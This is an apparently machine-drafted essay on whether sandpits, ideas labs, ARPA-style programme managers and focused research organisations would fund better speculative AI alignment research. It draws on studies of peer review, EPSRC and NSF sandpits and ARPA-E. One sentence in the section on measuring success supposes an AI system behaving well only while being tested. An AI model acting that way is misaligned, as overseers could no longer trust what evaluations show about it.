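# Do fast, collaborative funding formats produce better speculative AI safety research?

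## Speculative alignment research and how funders judge it

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on knowing whether they do. The problem arises because developers train modern AI systems instead of writing their behaviour line by line. They adjust billions of numbers inside a neural network until its outputs score well on examples and tests. A system that scores well may have acquired the intended goal or some other habit that earns the same scores, and developers cannot simply read off from the numbers which it acquired. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) pays outside researchers to work on this problem, and its *Our priority research areas* divides the work into stopping AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they attempt them, and designing systems that do not attempt them.

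Much alignment research is speculative, meaning that its chance of success is low or unknown and experts dispute its merit. Funders in many sciences worry that peer review, their usual way of choosing projects, leads them to reject such work. Some have tried faster and more collaborative formats: week-long workshops that end in grants, programme managers who choose projects on their own judgement, and temporary organisations built around a single technical goal. Researchers have studied these formats mostly in biomedicine, engineering and energy, so judging whether they would produce better alignment research means extrapolating from other fields.

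### Four kinds of speculative work

Alignment research covers very different activities. The mathematical theory of agents is at one end, and people often work on it alone. These theorists ask what it would mean for a system to have a goal, to reason about a world that contains the system itself, or to let its operators switch it off. They produce definitions and theorems, and the work costs roughly one salary. Even sympathetic experts disagree about whether the theorems will apply to the systems that companies build.

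Other researchers apply an outside discipline to alignment. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much computation a problem requires, includes proofs that a weak checker can catch the errors of a far more powerful prover by asking it the right questions. A person supervising an AI system that knows more than they do is in a similar position, so the theorems might apply to alignment too. But few people in either field know both the theorems and which alignment problems matter. AISI organizes its agenda by discipline so that newcomers can go straight to the questions closest to their training.

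Tools for proving software correct need a team of engineers. A programmer states in a mathematical language what a program must and must not do, and a computer checks a proof that the program complies for every possible input. Such tools could guarantee properties of code that an AI system writes, or of the software that confines the system. Researchers disagree about how much of AI safety the tools can cover, because someone must define "safe" precisely before a computer can check it.

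Other projects build shared tools and datasets for studying the inside of models, such as software for recording and altering a network's internal activity, or a collection of models with known flaws for researchers to practise on. This work is closer to building scientific equipment than to developing an idea. Academics get little credit for maintaining such resources, and companies have little reason to maintain them for their rivals.

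### Ordinary peer review

Peer review, as funders use the term, means choosing projects by combining the opinions of outside experts on written proposals. Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, trace the American version to the Office of Naval Research in the 1940s, where a grants manager who felt out of his depth would post a proposal to a colleague and follow up with a phone call. It has become more formal since. UKRI's *Review of peer review* (2023), which the firm Technopolis prepared for UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), a large public funder, reduces the process to four steps:

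1. The applicant submits a written proposal.
2. Office staff check that it is eligible and complete.
3. Two or three outside experts review it in writing, and a panel then ranks all the proposals from best to worst.
4. The funder's leadership signs off the result.

Review procedures differ between funders. At the UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a proposal needs highly supportive comments from at least two reviewers before it reaches a meeting, and the applicant has 14 days to answer the reviews, according to EPSRC's *Introduction to reviewing proposals*. At the US National Science Foundation (NSF), a staff programme officer reads the reviews and makes a recommendation to a division director. This can take up to six months, according to NSF's *Merit Review Process*.

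Peer review itself is also changing. After a 43-day government shutdown, NSF (2025) cut the minimum number of reviews from three to two and allowed its officers to recommend an award without any panel discussion. Under UKRI's *How we make decisions*, panels now sort proposals into three tiers where they can, and the funder may draw lots within the middle tier. Whether a new format beats peer review therefore depends a good deal on which funder's peer review it is compared with, and from which year.

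A speculative proposal can run into trouble at several of these points, including scoring. Franzoni and Veugelers (2025) explain in *Funding Breakthrough Research. An Update and Research Agenda* that many funders ask for a single number for a project's impact, which mixes how valuable the result would be with how likely it is. A reviewer who sees a small chance of an enormous result and one who sees a near-certain minor result may both give a 3, and the panel cannot tell the two judgments apart.

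Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran the most cited experiment on this subject. It took place in a real grant competition at an American medical school, on diseases of the hormone system, with $1 million in seed grants to be awarded at the second stage. The call drew 150 short proposals, each by a single author. The researchers recruited 142 of the school's own faculty as reviewers, both specialists and non-specialists in the disease area, and randomly assigned each of them fifteen proposals to score from 1 to 10 for likely impact. Reviewers did not know who had written the proposals, and they did not know or talk to one another. To measure novelty, a librarian tagged every proposal with terms from the standard index of medical topics, and the researchers calculated what share of its pairs of terms had never appeared together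 in the published literature.

More novel proposals scored lower overall, largely because of the penalty on the most novel fifth. Among the least novel proposals, a little more novelty raised the score. A linear estimate puts the most novel proposal 2.67 points out of ten below the least novel, though the actual relationship is not linear. Reviewers who knew the subject best gave the lowest scores, about a point below those who knew it least.

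The result about closeness is causal because it rests on 2,130 randomly assigned pairs of reviewer and proposal. The result about novelty is weaker because Boudreau and colleagues could not assign novelty at random. They relied instead on statistical controls, such as the applicant's publications and the proposal's length, which they had for only 689 of the pairs. They also did not observe the true quality of the proposals, and they concede that they cannot rule out that the most novel fifth deserved its marks.

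Carson and colleagues (2023) argue in *Choose Your Moments* that averaging scores works against novel ideas because such ideas rarely please every reviewer. If so, a format that lets one person overrule the group might get more of them funded, since that person could act on a single enthusiast's opinion. But the medical school's reviewers disagreed no more about novel proposals than about conventional ones. As a group, they scored the novel ones lower, so a search for proposals that divided reviewers would not have found the neglected work.

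Later evidence tends to point the same way, but studies differ on where the bias enters. Franzoni and Veugelers report a study of ten years of applications to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a private Danish funder. Individual reviewers gave novel and conventional proposals similar scores. After the panel met, however, novel proposals were 1.5 to 2 percentage points less likely to be funded than others with the same score, against an average success rate of 21.4%. In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) compared the riskiest tenth of 103,164 grant cycles at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with the safest. Renewal rates were 4.0 to 11.1 percentage points lower for the risky grants, depending on the measure of risk. Novelty was associated with higher renewal rates in the same data, so it should not be equated with risk. Azoulay and Greenblatt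 also allow that part of the penalty on risk may be sensible. There is also a newer pressure towards familiar ideas. According to Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants, study finds* (2026), proposals with stronger signs of AI-assisted writing won NIH funding more often and tended to resemble ideas the agency had already funded.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from biomedicine, and only the direction of the effect plausibly carries over to alignment. Medicine has many reviewers, whereas few people are well placed to judge a proposal in the theory of agents, and many of them have already taken a public position on whether the approach can work. Based on the medical result, we would expect them to score such proposals harshly. Boudreau and colleagues found no sign that reviewers were protecting their own interests, but their study hid every name, which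 is difficult to do in a field where people recognise each other's ideas.

### Three formats and three kinds of speed

A sandpit is a residential workshop of about five days where strangers form teams, develop projects and compete for reserved funding. NSF and some other funders call it an ideas lab and often ask for a full written proposal afterwards. Mentors criticise and rank the projects while the teams are still developing them, which is called real-time peer review. The funding decision at the end of the week is based on a pitch and on what the mentors saw during the workshop.

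The ARPA model is named after the US defence research agency now called DARPA. Under this model, a programme manager, who is a technical expert on a short contract, designs a research programme and picks its projects. The manager may read outside reviews but need not follow them, and can change or stop projects after the award as results come in.

A focused research organisation (FRO) is a time-limited non-profit team, run like a start-up, that builds one tool, dataset or method as a public good. Its funders make one large decision at the start, based on the technical plan and the people who propose to carry it out.

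Enthusiasts describe all three formats as rapid, which can mean quick decisions, quick payment or quick changes of course. Few formats offer all of these. A sandpit reaches its decision within a week, but its organisers must first recruit participants, and where a written proposal follows, the money may arrive no sooner than an ordinary grant would. Programme managers can decide quickly when they bypass review altogether, as several funders found when they used this route for COVID-19 research, according to UKRI. At the energy agency ARPA-E, however, a manager chooses only after a short concept paper, a full proposal, outside reviews and the applicant's reply. Any speed comes later, when managers steer the funded projects. An FRO may take a long time to set up, but its director can then move engineers to a new task the next morning without asking a funder.

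How much each of these matters depends on the work. A tool for studying the inside of models can become outdated when developers change how they build models, so its makers need to be able to change their plans. A theorist between jobs mostly needs the payment, while a complexity theorist with a university post may be in no hurry.

### What "better" could mean

A funder who asks whether a format produces better research might mean more novel research. Novelty is the easiest quality to count but the least valuable in itself, since many novel proposals have no real potential, as Franzoni and Veugelers point out. Counting it also requires a well-indexed literature, such as medicine's. Much alignment work is harder to count because it appears on forums and company websites, outside the databases, and its vocabulary has not settled.

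Another possible measure is average output, such as papers, citations or software per project. Franzoni and Veugelers summarise evidence that novel papers take longer to become highly cited and appear in journals of lower standing, so a citation count after two or three years would undervalue the projects the funder was hoping for. Outputs are also hard to compare across alignment projects. A year's work might produce one theorem, or a dataset whose value depends on what other people do with it, and an alignment paper may collect citations because it helps companies build products.

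Most funders of speculative research would say they want rare, large successes. These can be recognised only afterwards, and in alignment perhaps not even then. Engineers can check whether a new battery holds its charge, but a theorem about agents can be correct and irrelevant, and when a tool explains why a model gave some answer, there is no known correct explanation to compare with. Researchers can create a test with a known answer by planting a flaw in a model and asking others to find it, though a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arose by itself. Proofs about software are a partial exception because a computer checks them, but the specification may still fail to capture what people wanted. All of this is harder because a system that might attempt harmful actions might also behave well while somebody is testing it.

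Lastly, a funder might want work that would not otherwise exist. There is some sign that scientists have such work in mind. Azoulay and Greenblatt cite a survey of scientists funded by Fast Grants, a quick-turnaround programme from the COVID-19 pandemic, in which 78% said they would change their research significantly if funders' demands did not constrain them. But these scientists worked in another field, and they did not have to act on their answers.

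### The missing counterfactual

To know whether a grant led to new work, we would need to know what would have happened to the same people and ideas under another way of funding, which nobody can observe. Most studies cannot even follow rejected applicants, because funders have scores for every application but outcomes only for the ones they funded (Wang, 2026, *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*).

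Wang avoided this problem by studying papers instead of grants. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, publishes its reviews of rejected submissions as well as accepted ones, and Wang could trace citations for most of the 10,625 eligible rejections. A high average score predicted later citations better than one reviewer's strong support did. Machine learning is closer to alignment than medicine is. But a finished paper is easier to judge than a plan, and it exists even if it is rejected, whereas a rejected project may never happen.

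Even good data on outcomes would leave open whether a format succeeds because it chooses good projects or because it improves the ones it chooses. Franzoni and Veugelers describe a comparison between biomedical researchers supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder, and others with NIH grants. The Hughes group's work was more novel and produced more hits and more flops. Hughes selects people differently, but it also gives longer grants and does not demand early results, and the comparison cannot show which of these made the difference. These effects are even harder to separate in a sandpit, because selection and improvement happen together in the same week. If sandpit projects succeed, the mentors may have chosen well, the week may have improved the ideas, or people willing to spend five days with strangers may have been heading for interesting work anyway.

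Comparing winners with losers can also overstate a grant's benefit if the competition makes the losers' work less novel. Young researchers who won European Research Council grants went on to produce more novel work than those who lost. Franzoni and Veugelers report that part of this gap arose because the losers moved to safer topics, apparently to improve their chances next time.

The cleanest remedy is to assign applicants to formats at random. Azoulay (2023) has proposed randomised trials for reforms to NIH's peer review. A cheaper substitute is to collect review scores but let someone overrule them, as ARPA-E does. This allowed Goldstein and Kearney to reconstruct the portfolio ARPA-E would have funded on scores alone. An alignment funder could copy either approach. Even without them, some cases are easier to interpret than others. If a complexity theorist with no previous interest in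 alignment attends a workshop and publishes on it a year later, the workshop probably contributed. A theorist of agents who had already worked unpaid for years would quite possibly have continued anyway.

Random assignment does not help much, though, if the outcome of interest is rare. Suppose that 2% of projects under ordinary peer review turn into breakthroughs and that a new format doubles the rate to 4%, which would be a triumph. Suppose also that the evaluator keeps to the usual standards: a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists (the significance level) and an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the power). The number of projects needed in each group is then

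n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.04 × 0.96 + 0.02 × 0.98) ÷ (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 1,140

The values 1.96 and 0.84 are standard for 5% significance and 80% power. The middle term measures how much the two groups vary by chance. The last term is the square of the gap between the rates, which is why detecting a small gap takes such a large sample.

A sandpit funds a handful of projects. At five per event, one arm of the trial would need 228 sandpits. A single event would yield no breakthrough 82% of the time at the higher rate and 90% of the time at the lower one, so the absence of a breakthrough is very weak evidence about the format. A breakthrough is also weak evidence, since an event is only about twice as likely to produce one under the good format as under the ordinary one. The calculation also assumes that projects are independent. Projects from one sandpit share mentors, participants and a theme,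 and if their outcomes are even slightly correlated (a coefficient of 0.1, say), each group would need about 1,600 projects instead of 1,140.

Evaluators need fewer projects when the outcome they measure is more common. With about 200 projects in each group, they could detect a rise from 10% to 20% in the share that win further funding, and a large funder could reach that number in a few years. But further funding reflects another funder's opinion of the work, and in alignment that funder also has no correct answers to check the work against.

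## How sandpits and ideas labs form teams and choose projects

EPSRC devised the sandpit in 2003 to produce research that, in the words of its *IDEAS Factory*, "would be difficult to conceive under normal circumstances". Knowinnovation, a firm that helped with the early design, has since run dozens of the events and describes them in *Ideas Lab* (2014), an article for the Computing Research Association (CRA). NSF held its first ideas lab jointly with EPSRC in 2009, and Norwegian and Austrian funders later adopted the format.

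### Why mixed teams struggle to win ordinary grants

People from different fields can apply together for an ordinary grant, but they seem less likely to get one. Banal-Estañol, Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo (2019), in *Evaluation in Research Funding Agencies*, studied 17,835 applications to EPSRC from 1996 to 2007, all involving engineers at 40 major UK universities. EPSRC funded 34% of the applications. They measured each team's diversity by how many fields its members had published in, whether they did basic or applied work, where they had taken their doctorates, and how much their citation records differed. More diverse teams won funding less often. A lead applicant with a doctorate from another university was 3.1 percentage points less likely to succeed than a similar applicant with one from their own university. Much of the penalty on diversity disappeared when a full professor led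 the team.

Reviewers might have had good reason to mark these teams down, so Banal-Estañol and colleagues also looked at results. They found 963 papers that acknowledged grants to 1,493 projects funded between 2005 and 2007, and counted a project as successful if its citations put it in the top quarter. Teams whose members covered more fields or came from more universities were more likely to succeed. Mixing basic with applied researchers, or strong citation records with weak ones, made no clear difference.

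This is independent work on a large sample, but its measure of success is weaker than it sounds. An earlier version, *Key success drivers in public research grants* (Banal-Estanol, Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo, 2016), reported that only 383 of the 1,493 projects (26%) had any traceable paper. Being in the top quarter therefore meant little more than having published something by 2010 that acknowledged the grant. The study also has no results for rejected projects. If reviewers held diverse teams to a higher standard, the funded ones would have been unusually strong and would have done well anyway. The researchers tried to correct for this by using changes in EPSRC's generosity from quarter to quarter, which affected a proposal's chances but presumably not its quality.

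The earlier version also reports that teams whose members had not applied together before won funding less often and, when they did win it, were less likely to publish. This result is awkward for sandpits, which often team up strangers. Reviewers who doubted that strangers would work well together may have been right, although new teams may need longer than the study allowed. A complexity theorist and a machine-learning engineer who proposed a joint alignment project would plausibly meet the same doubts from reviewers, and might start just as slowly.

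### Choosing people before there are projects

Sandpit organisers choose people before projects, which reverses the usual order. About six months before the event, EPSRC appoints a director, usually from a university or company, who helps recruit expert mentors. The director and mentors then choose 20 to 30 participants, according to EPSRC's *Sandpits*. Applicants need no previous knowledge of the problem, but they must be able to work in a team and explain their research to people outside their field.

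Marian Scott of the University of Glasgow applied for a sandpit on water, energy and food that EPSRC held in January 2015. In *The Sandpit Experience* (2015), Scott recalls that the application form was simple and asked much more about teamwork and experience of mixed projects than about disciplinary knowledge. The instructions said that psychologists would help with the selection. Scott did not expect to be selected, but got in and went on to lead one of the funded projects.

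The American form gives more weight to expertise. In NSF's *Ideas Lab* (2023), a call for projects on personalised engineering education, applicants have up to 450 words to describe their background and what they could contribute. They then have 500 words to answer five questions about themselves, including how they handle conflict when a group changes their ideas. NSF uses these answers to judge suitability "independent of your research track record". Each person applies alone, without naming collaborators.

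This lets a funder admit someone with a promising background and no publications on the topic, which would be useful in alignment, where many relevant experts work in other fields. But applicants can easily embellish a short description of their own teamwork, and the questions may put off people who think best alone. Places can also be scarce. About 170 people applied for the 30 places at the joint British and American event in 2009.

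### The five days

Participants must attend throughout. In October 2013, 29 people met at a conference centre in Atlanta to compete for $3–5 million for research on using large datasets in education. According to CRA, they spent most of Monday learning about each other's work. On Tuesday they listened to experts and practitioners, and discussed whether the organisers had posed the right question. Some groups did not begin to form around particular problems until the middle of Wednesday.

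The organisers delay this narrowing. If people chose teams on the first morning, they would probably choose familiar subjects and propose something they had already half planned. To prevent this, professional facilitators run exercises, some of which have little to do with the topic. EPSRC's suggestions include drawing cartoon strips, building structures out of pebbles and learning a musical instrument for an evening. Scott's group held a photography competition on the Wednesday afternoon.

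From Wednesday evening onwards, the groups write rough proposals, present them for real-time peer review, and often split up and form again. If a mentor points out a flaw on Thursday morning, the team can fix it or abandon the idea by the afternoon, whereas in ordinary peer review the reviewer writes the flaw down and the proposal loses marks. The other participants comment as well, so people help to improve projects that are competing with their own.

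On the last day, each team makes a final pitch. At EPSRC events, the proposals are ranked using the sandpit's criteria and the whole group's feedback, and the director and mentors then recommend which to fund. Scott's team submitted a short document on Thursday evening and was interviewed by a large panel on Friday morning. Scott learned the result that afternoon.

Neither the director nor the mentors can receive any of the money, so EPSRC calls them impartial referees. This rule removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but by Friday the mentors have been advising the teams for days, and some of the projects they rank contain their own suggestions. They have also heard one another's opinions all week, so their judgments are less independent than those of reviewers who never meet.

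According to EPSRC, a sandpit may lead to one large project, several smaller ones, or a mixture that includes feasibility studies and overseas visits. Some American events involve much larger sums. NSF's *Ideas Lab* (2024), on making biological products without living cells, offered up to $40 million for two to eight projects and involved 30 to 40 participants. They also had to agree on technical goals and how to measure progress towards them, so they helped design the programme as well as the projects.

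### The written proposal

Successful teams do not get the money immediately after the workshop. Scott's team had to write and cost a full proposal in a fairly short time before its £1.4 million project could start. The 2009 event in Virginia was on synthetic biology, the engineering of new biological parts and organisms, according to eCALS's *Respond by Jan. 15 to participate in workshop*. NSF told applicants that successful teams would have eight weeks to write their proposals.

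The UK and the US handle the proposal differently. UKRI's *Metascience sandpit*, a 2026 competition for up to £3 million on better ways to measure research, asks successful teams for a full proposal after the mentors have made their recommendation. The proposal must match the project from the workshop, and funding is conditional on receiving it. NSF sends the proposals through its ordinary merit review and funds only some of them, so a team chosen at the workshop can still be rejected. The second review gives specialists a chance to catch errors that the mentors missed, but it also brings back the written review that the workshop was supposed to avoid.

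| Event | Applications due | Workshop | Full proposals due | Weeks from application to full proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic biology (US and UK) | 15 January 2009 | 30 March to 3 April 2009 | Eight weeks after the workshop | 19 |
| Engineering education (US) | 29 November 2023 | Three days in the week of 26 February 2024, then online meetings | 8 May 2024 | 23 |
| Research metrics (UK) | 26 February 2026 | Four days between 15 and 23 April 2026, two of them online | 3 June 2026 | 14 |

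NSF published the engineering education call on 27 September 2023. If the final review took the six months NSF allows for ordinary proposals, teams would have heard the decision in November 2024, more than thirteen months after the call. That is too long for an alignment researcher between jobs to wait.

The 2026 British event also shows that funders use sandpits for more than speculative research. UKRI wanted measures that funders could use after twelve months, and ruled out exploratory, open-ended work.

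### What evaluations have found

EPSRC says its sandpit workshops have produced research that might not otherwise have happened, and it quotes an independent evaluation panel that found "a universally positive impact for those attending". The panel credited sandpits with creating lasting research communities and making participants more open to creative work. These findings describe effects on people and don't show whether the research was better.

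In 2014, Norway's research council held its first sandpit, called an Idélab, on energy, carbon emissions and resource use. *Research Funding is critical to societally relevant research* (Benneworth and Maxwell, 2018) is by two people who studied the Idélab as members of a fifth project, which followed the other four to see whether scientists took public values into account. They interviewed researchers and a representative of the council.

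Benneworth and Maxwell found some cases where mixing disciplines changed the science. One team had considered capturing carbon by encouraging blooms of bacteria at sea. Its social researchers found that the public would not accept genetically modified organisms in the ocean, however safe, and the team gave up the idea despite the papers and patents it might have produced. Benneworth and Maxwell think this worked because the natural scientists respected the social researchers' knowledge, and they say such respect is often missing in mixed teams.

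But participants also complained about the funder. Every project had to combine at least two of nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology, the fields the event's funding came from. Maxwell, Benneworth and Siefkes report that this rule was in the Norwegian call but not the English one, and that the organisers played it down for the first few days. Participants therefore started the week thinking without restrictions and then had to drop ideas that did not fit. One researcher said that next time they would be "less open-minded, and more targeted towards what the funders actually want". Maxwell and colleagues describe a similar problem at an Austrian sandpit, where the funder would pay only for applied research. The Norwegian council acknowledged the criticism and tried to address it at later events.

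The Idélab study consists of interviews about one event, conducted by people who took part in the programme. It can show how a rule frustrated participants, but not whether the discarded ideas were good. The practical lesson probably applies to alignment too. A funder with a fixed agenda should announce it before anyone applies, because participants who learn of it on the fourth day will have wasted three days of work.

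Circle U., an alliance of nine European universities, held two shorter sandpits in 2022 and 2023. Each lasted two days and brought together about 20 researchers who had never met, from fields as far apart as mathematics and literature. Neither had a set theme. Soriano Redondo evaluated both in *Fostering interdisciplinary collaboration* (2024), using observation, surveys, focus groups and interviews. Almost all the participants reported more interest in working across disciplines. In 2023, 14 of the 19 participants formed collaborations and prepared four proposals, three of which won funding.

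Those numbers are encouraging, but we should expect a two-day event designed to form teams to produce some. The organisers also chose people already interested in interdisciplinary work, many of whom might have found collaborators elsewhere. The money came from Circle U.'s own seed fund, so we can't infer from the success rate how an outside funder would have judged the proposals. Soriano Redondo, who works at King's College London, a member of the alliance, says that the longer-term results still need study.

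### The nitrogen ideas lab

The results of a sandpit's projects are a more direct way to judge it. In 2012 NSF and the UK's biology funder, BBSRC, held an ideas lab on how crops might obtain nitrogen without artificial fertiliser. Air is mostly nitrogen, but plants cannot use it until it is converted into another chemical form, a process called fixing. Some bacteria fix nitrogen with an enzyme called nitrogenase, but oxygen stops the enzyme from working, which makes it hard to use inside a plant.

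In August 2013, the funders announced four awards worth about $12.7 million in total (R&D World, *International collaborations to design crops of the future*, 2013). The largest, $5.09 million, went to a team that planned to engineer a partnership between cereals and nitrogen-fixing bacteria. A second team received $3.87 million to give a photosynthetic microbe the ability to fix nitrogen. The other two teams received just under $1.9 million each. One wanted to build a nitrogen-fixing module that could work inside a cell. The other wanted to search volcanoes and coal fires for a bacterium that scientists had recorded only once and that supposedly had an oxygen-tolerant nitrogenase.

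The list of winners is mixed evidence that the event brought strangers together. Several teams combined British and American laboratories, but three of the four leaders of the $3.87 million project worked at the same university. Two scientists were each on two winning teams, so some participants gained much more from the week than others.

The search for the bacterium ended in a clear negative result. MacKellar, Lieber and colleagues (2016), a group that included two of the project's leaders, published it as *Streptomyces thermoautotrophicus does not fix nitrogen*. They grew the original strain and two new ones in isotope-labeled nitrogen gas and found that the bacteria did not take it up. The bacterium's genome also lacked the genes that earlier researchers had reported for the enzyme. They concluded that the oxygen-tolerant enzyme almost certainly did not exist.

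The project on photosynthetic microbes took a step that its team had planned. Liu, Liberton and colleagues (2018), working with the project's leader, reported in *Engineering Nitrogen Fixation Activity in an Oxygenic Phototroph* that they had moved 35 genes from a nitrogen-fixing species into one that could not fix nitrogen, and had measured nitrogen-fixing activity in the recipient. This is still a long way from a cereal crop that needs no fertiliser.

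The two projects produced one dead end and one partial success, which is roughly what a funder of speculative research should expect. Neither result shows that the ideas lab was necessary, since the scientists already had relevant expertise and might have found the money elsewhere. The failed search was still useful because it settled the question. The team could do this with a standard chemical test for whether an organism fixes nitrogen, but few alignment projects have a comparable test.

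### Experiments on arranged meetings

Bringing people together is the part of a sandpit that researchers have tested most rigorously. In a grant competition at Harvard Medical School, Boudreau, Brady and colleagues randomly assigned scientists to 90-minute sessions where people shared information about their work (*A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, 2017). Two scientists who had been in the same session were 75% more likely to apply for a grant together than two who had not. Any given pair was unlikely to apply together, so the absolute increase was small. Because the assignment was random, the increase can be attributed to the shared session.

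Zajdela, Huynh and colleagues (2021) studied events closer to a sandpit in *Catalyzing collaborations*. At the Scialog conferences, run by an American foundation, scientists spend several days in discussion groups chosen by the organisers, then form teams to compete for seed funding. Across five years of conferences, people assigned to spend more time together had more than eight times the odds of forming a team. The assignments were not purely random, so this is weaker evidence of causation than the Harvard experiment.

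Both studies count collaborations but do not show that the resulting research was better, and the earlier EPSRC data suggest that new teams may publish less at first. The Harvard result suggests that 90 minutes can create new partnerships between scientists at one institution, so a funder should ask whether five days in a hotel adds enough to justify the cost. The longer event may be worthwhile for people who first have to learn each other's vocabulary, such as a complexity theorist and an alignment researcher, while an afternoon may be enough for people who already read each other's work online.

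### Comparing sandpits with ordinary grants

None of these evaluations compares sandpit projects with projects that won ordinary grants. They support the claim that arranged meetings lead people to form teams they probably would not have formed otherwise. It is still unknown, in alignment and in other fields, whether those teams do more novel or more important research than an ordinary competition would have funded.

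The Research on Research Institute's *Funding high-risk research* describes such a comparison for 1000 Ideas, a programme at the Austrian Science Fund (FWF) in which experts screen out weak proposals and a lottery helps to choose among the rest. Citations varied more among its projects than among those funded by FWF's conventional grants, as one might hope from a programme that takes risks. EPSRC and NSF also run conventional competitions alongside their sandpits and ideas labs, so they could make a similar comparison, though they would have to match projects by topic and size.

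For a better test, a funder with 170 applications and 30 places could pick the 60 most suitable people, invite half of them by lottery, and follow all 60 for two years. Suppose 20% of those not invited started a funded project with someone from another field in that time, and attending raised the share to 55%. About 27 people in each group would be enough to detect that difference at the usual 5% significance level with 80% power. In practice the funder would need several events, because people who join the same team succeed or fail together. It would also have to let those not invited compete for other funding, or the comparison would mostly measure the effect of having a grant.

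## How ARPA-style programme managers choose, steer and stop projects

Under the ARPA model, one programme manager chooses the projects, usually after months spent deciding what the money should achieve, whereas at a sandpit a group of mentors chooses them. The best-documented example is ARPA-E, an agency inside the US Department of Energy that funds risky energy technology. It began work in 2009, modelled on DARPA, and by 2017 it had about 15 programme managers and $280 million a year, compared with nearly 100 managers and $3 billion at DARPA. Unlike DARPA, ARPA-E has outside experts score every full proposal, so researchers can compare its managers' choices with peer review, which nobody has been able to do for sandpits.

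### Hiring a manager and setting a target

ARPA-E hires each manager for a renewable three-year term and can ignore civil service rules when hiring. New programmes come almost entirely from ideas that candidates pitch at their job interviews, according to *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), a review by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. The agency is therefore largely choosing a research topic when it chooses a manager.

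Once in post, the manager reads, visits laboratories and holds workshops to find a technical gap that companies and other funders have neglected. One early manager spent six months asking people working in energy what was missing from research on power grids. Managers also try out their ideas on colleagues elsewhere in the department. One manager told the National Academies' committee that blank stares, or the reply "that will never work", were signs of a promising idea. The other managers then attack the plan at a meeting, and the head of the agency decides whether it goes ahead.

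The result is a public call for proposals with numerical targets. In 2010, for example, ARPA-E asked for electric-car batteries that would cost no more than $250 per kilowatt-hour, when a typical battery system cost $800 to $1,200. It did not specify the chemistry or manufacturing process.

Managers typically spend the first 12 to 18 months of a three-year term designing their programme, soliciting proposals and looking after projects they have inherited. An alignment funder that hired a new manager and copied this procedure might wait more than a year for its first project to start.

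### From concept paper to portfolio

Applicants first send a concept paper of five to seven pages. Outside reviewers score it, with half the marks for potential impact and half for scientific merit, and the manager then draws up a list of applicants to encourage. By the end of 2015, ARPA-E had received 10,227 concept papers and encouraged full proposals for 19% of them, which spared most of the other applicants the work of writing one.

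A second set of reviewers scores the full proposals from 1 to 5 on four criteria. In most calls, impact, merit and the team's qualifications each count for 30% of the overall score, and the management plan for 10%. Applicants can read the reviews and reply, often in four pages or fewer. The manager considers all of this and recommends a set of projects to the head of the agency, who nearly always agrees.

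Managers choose proposals as a set because they want several different routes to the same target. The battery programme funded new electrode materials, new manufacturing processes and batteries that did not use lithium. A reviewer who has read only a few of the proposals cannot tell whether the programme already has enough of one kind. Managers may pass over a high-scoring proposal because they think the reviewers are wrong, or because they agree that it is good but already have two like it.

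### Changing and stopping projects

After selection, the manager and the team spend about 90 days negotiating a budget and milestones. They work backwards from the final goal to set a series of tests that the project must pass to continue. The first test usually comes early in the second year. Teams tend to propose milestones they know they can reach, and the agency pushes for harder ones. The contract lets ARPA-E intervene at any time, redirect the technical work or end the project. In return, ARPA-E sets aside the money for the whole project at the start, so a team that meets its milestones need not worry about the next year's budget.

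The team reports every quarter, and the manager rates the project green, yellow or red. The National Academies found that 55% of these ratings were green, 38% yellow and 7% red. Projects rated red often stayed red, but some recovered, and no fixed rule forced a manager to stop a project after several red ratings. Managers added or deleted milestones in at least 45% of projects. The share of projects whose milestones changed is probably higher, because the agency's database did not record changes to the content or date of an existing milestone.

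Termination was much less common. When Congress set up the agency, it expected managers to start projects quickly and stop them just as quickly if they missed their milestones. ARPA-E ended 25 of 440 projects early, or about 6%, and the average project received an extra $200,000 and six months. Managers evidently used their authority mostly to steer projects, though the possibility of termination may have made teams more willing to accept changes.

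The ratings are weak evidence about whether the steering worked, because the person who awards them can also change the milestones. Seventy percent of projects changed managers at least once, and the National Academies found no link between these changes and early termination or a poor final rating. Projects that changed managers were more likely to file for a patent. But a project that runs longer has more time both to change managers and to file for a patent, and the analysis adjusted for planned length, not actual length.

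### How far managers depart from the reviewers

Reviewers and managers often disagreed. Goldstein and Kearney analysed 1,216 full proposals that ARPA-E received from 2009 to 2015 for programmes with a specific technical target. The agency selected 31% of them. Most proposals had two to four reviews.

Goldstein and Kearney ranked the proposals within each programme by reviewers' mean score to find out which would have been funded on scores alone. They called a selected project "promoted" if its score was too low for it to have been funded this way. In the battery programme, for instance, the manager chose nine of 74 proposals, so any chosen project outside the top nine counted as promoted. Of the 165 projects that had finished by the end of 2015, which had received $393 million in total, 55% were promoted. The share was 52% when proposals were ranked by their lowest score and 47% when they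 were ranked by their highest.

If managers had ignored the scores, about 69% of the projects would have been promoted ones, since the agency rejected that share of proposals. By this measure, the managers' choices were closer to a lottery than to a ranking by score. They may still have had good reasons that the scores did not capture.

Goldstein and Kearney used a regression to estimate how much the scores mattered:

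chance of selection = constant + b × score + programme effect + error

The coefficient b is the change in the chance of selection when the score rises by one point. The programme effect limits comparisons to proposals in the same programme. They repeated the calculation with different summaries of the reviewers' scores.

| Scores included | Change in chance of selection per extra point, in percentage points |
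|---|---|
| Mean only | 19.4 |
| Highest only | 17.4 |
| Lowest only | 7.8 |
| Highest and lowest together | 16.1 for the highest, 2.6 for the lowest |
| Highest, lowest and median together | 5.6 for the highest, −3.3 for the lowest, 16.4 for the median |

A proposal with a mean score of 4 was about 19 percentage points more likely to be selected than one with a mean of 3. If proposals had been selected strictly by mean score, the difference would have been 47 points. The mean score and the programme together explained only 13% of the variation in which proposals were selected.

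When the regression includes both the highest and the lowest score, the lowest has almost no effect: the estimate is 2.6 points, which is smaller than the margin of error. Managers seem to have cared much more about whether someone strongly favoured a proposal than about whether someone else strongly opposed it.

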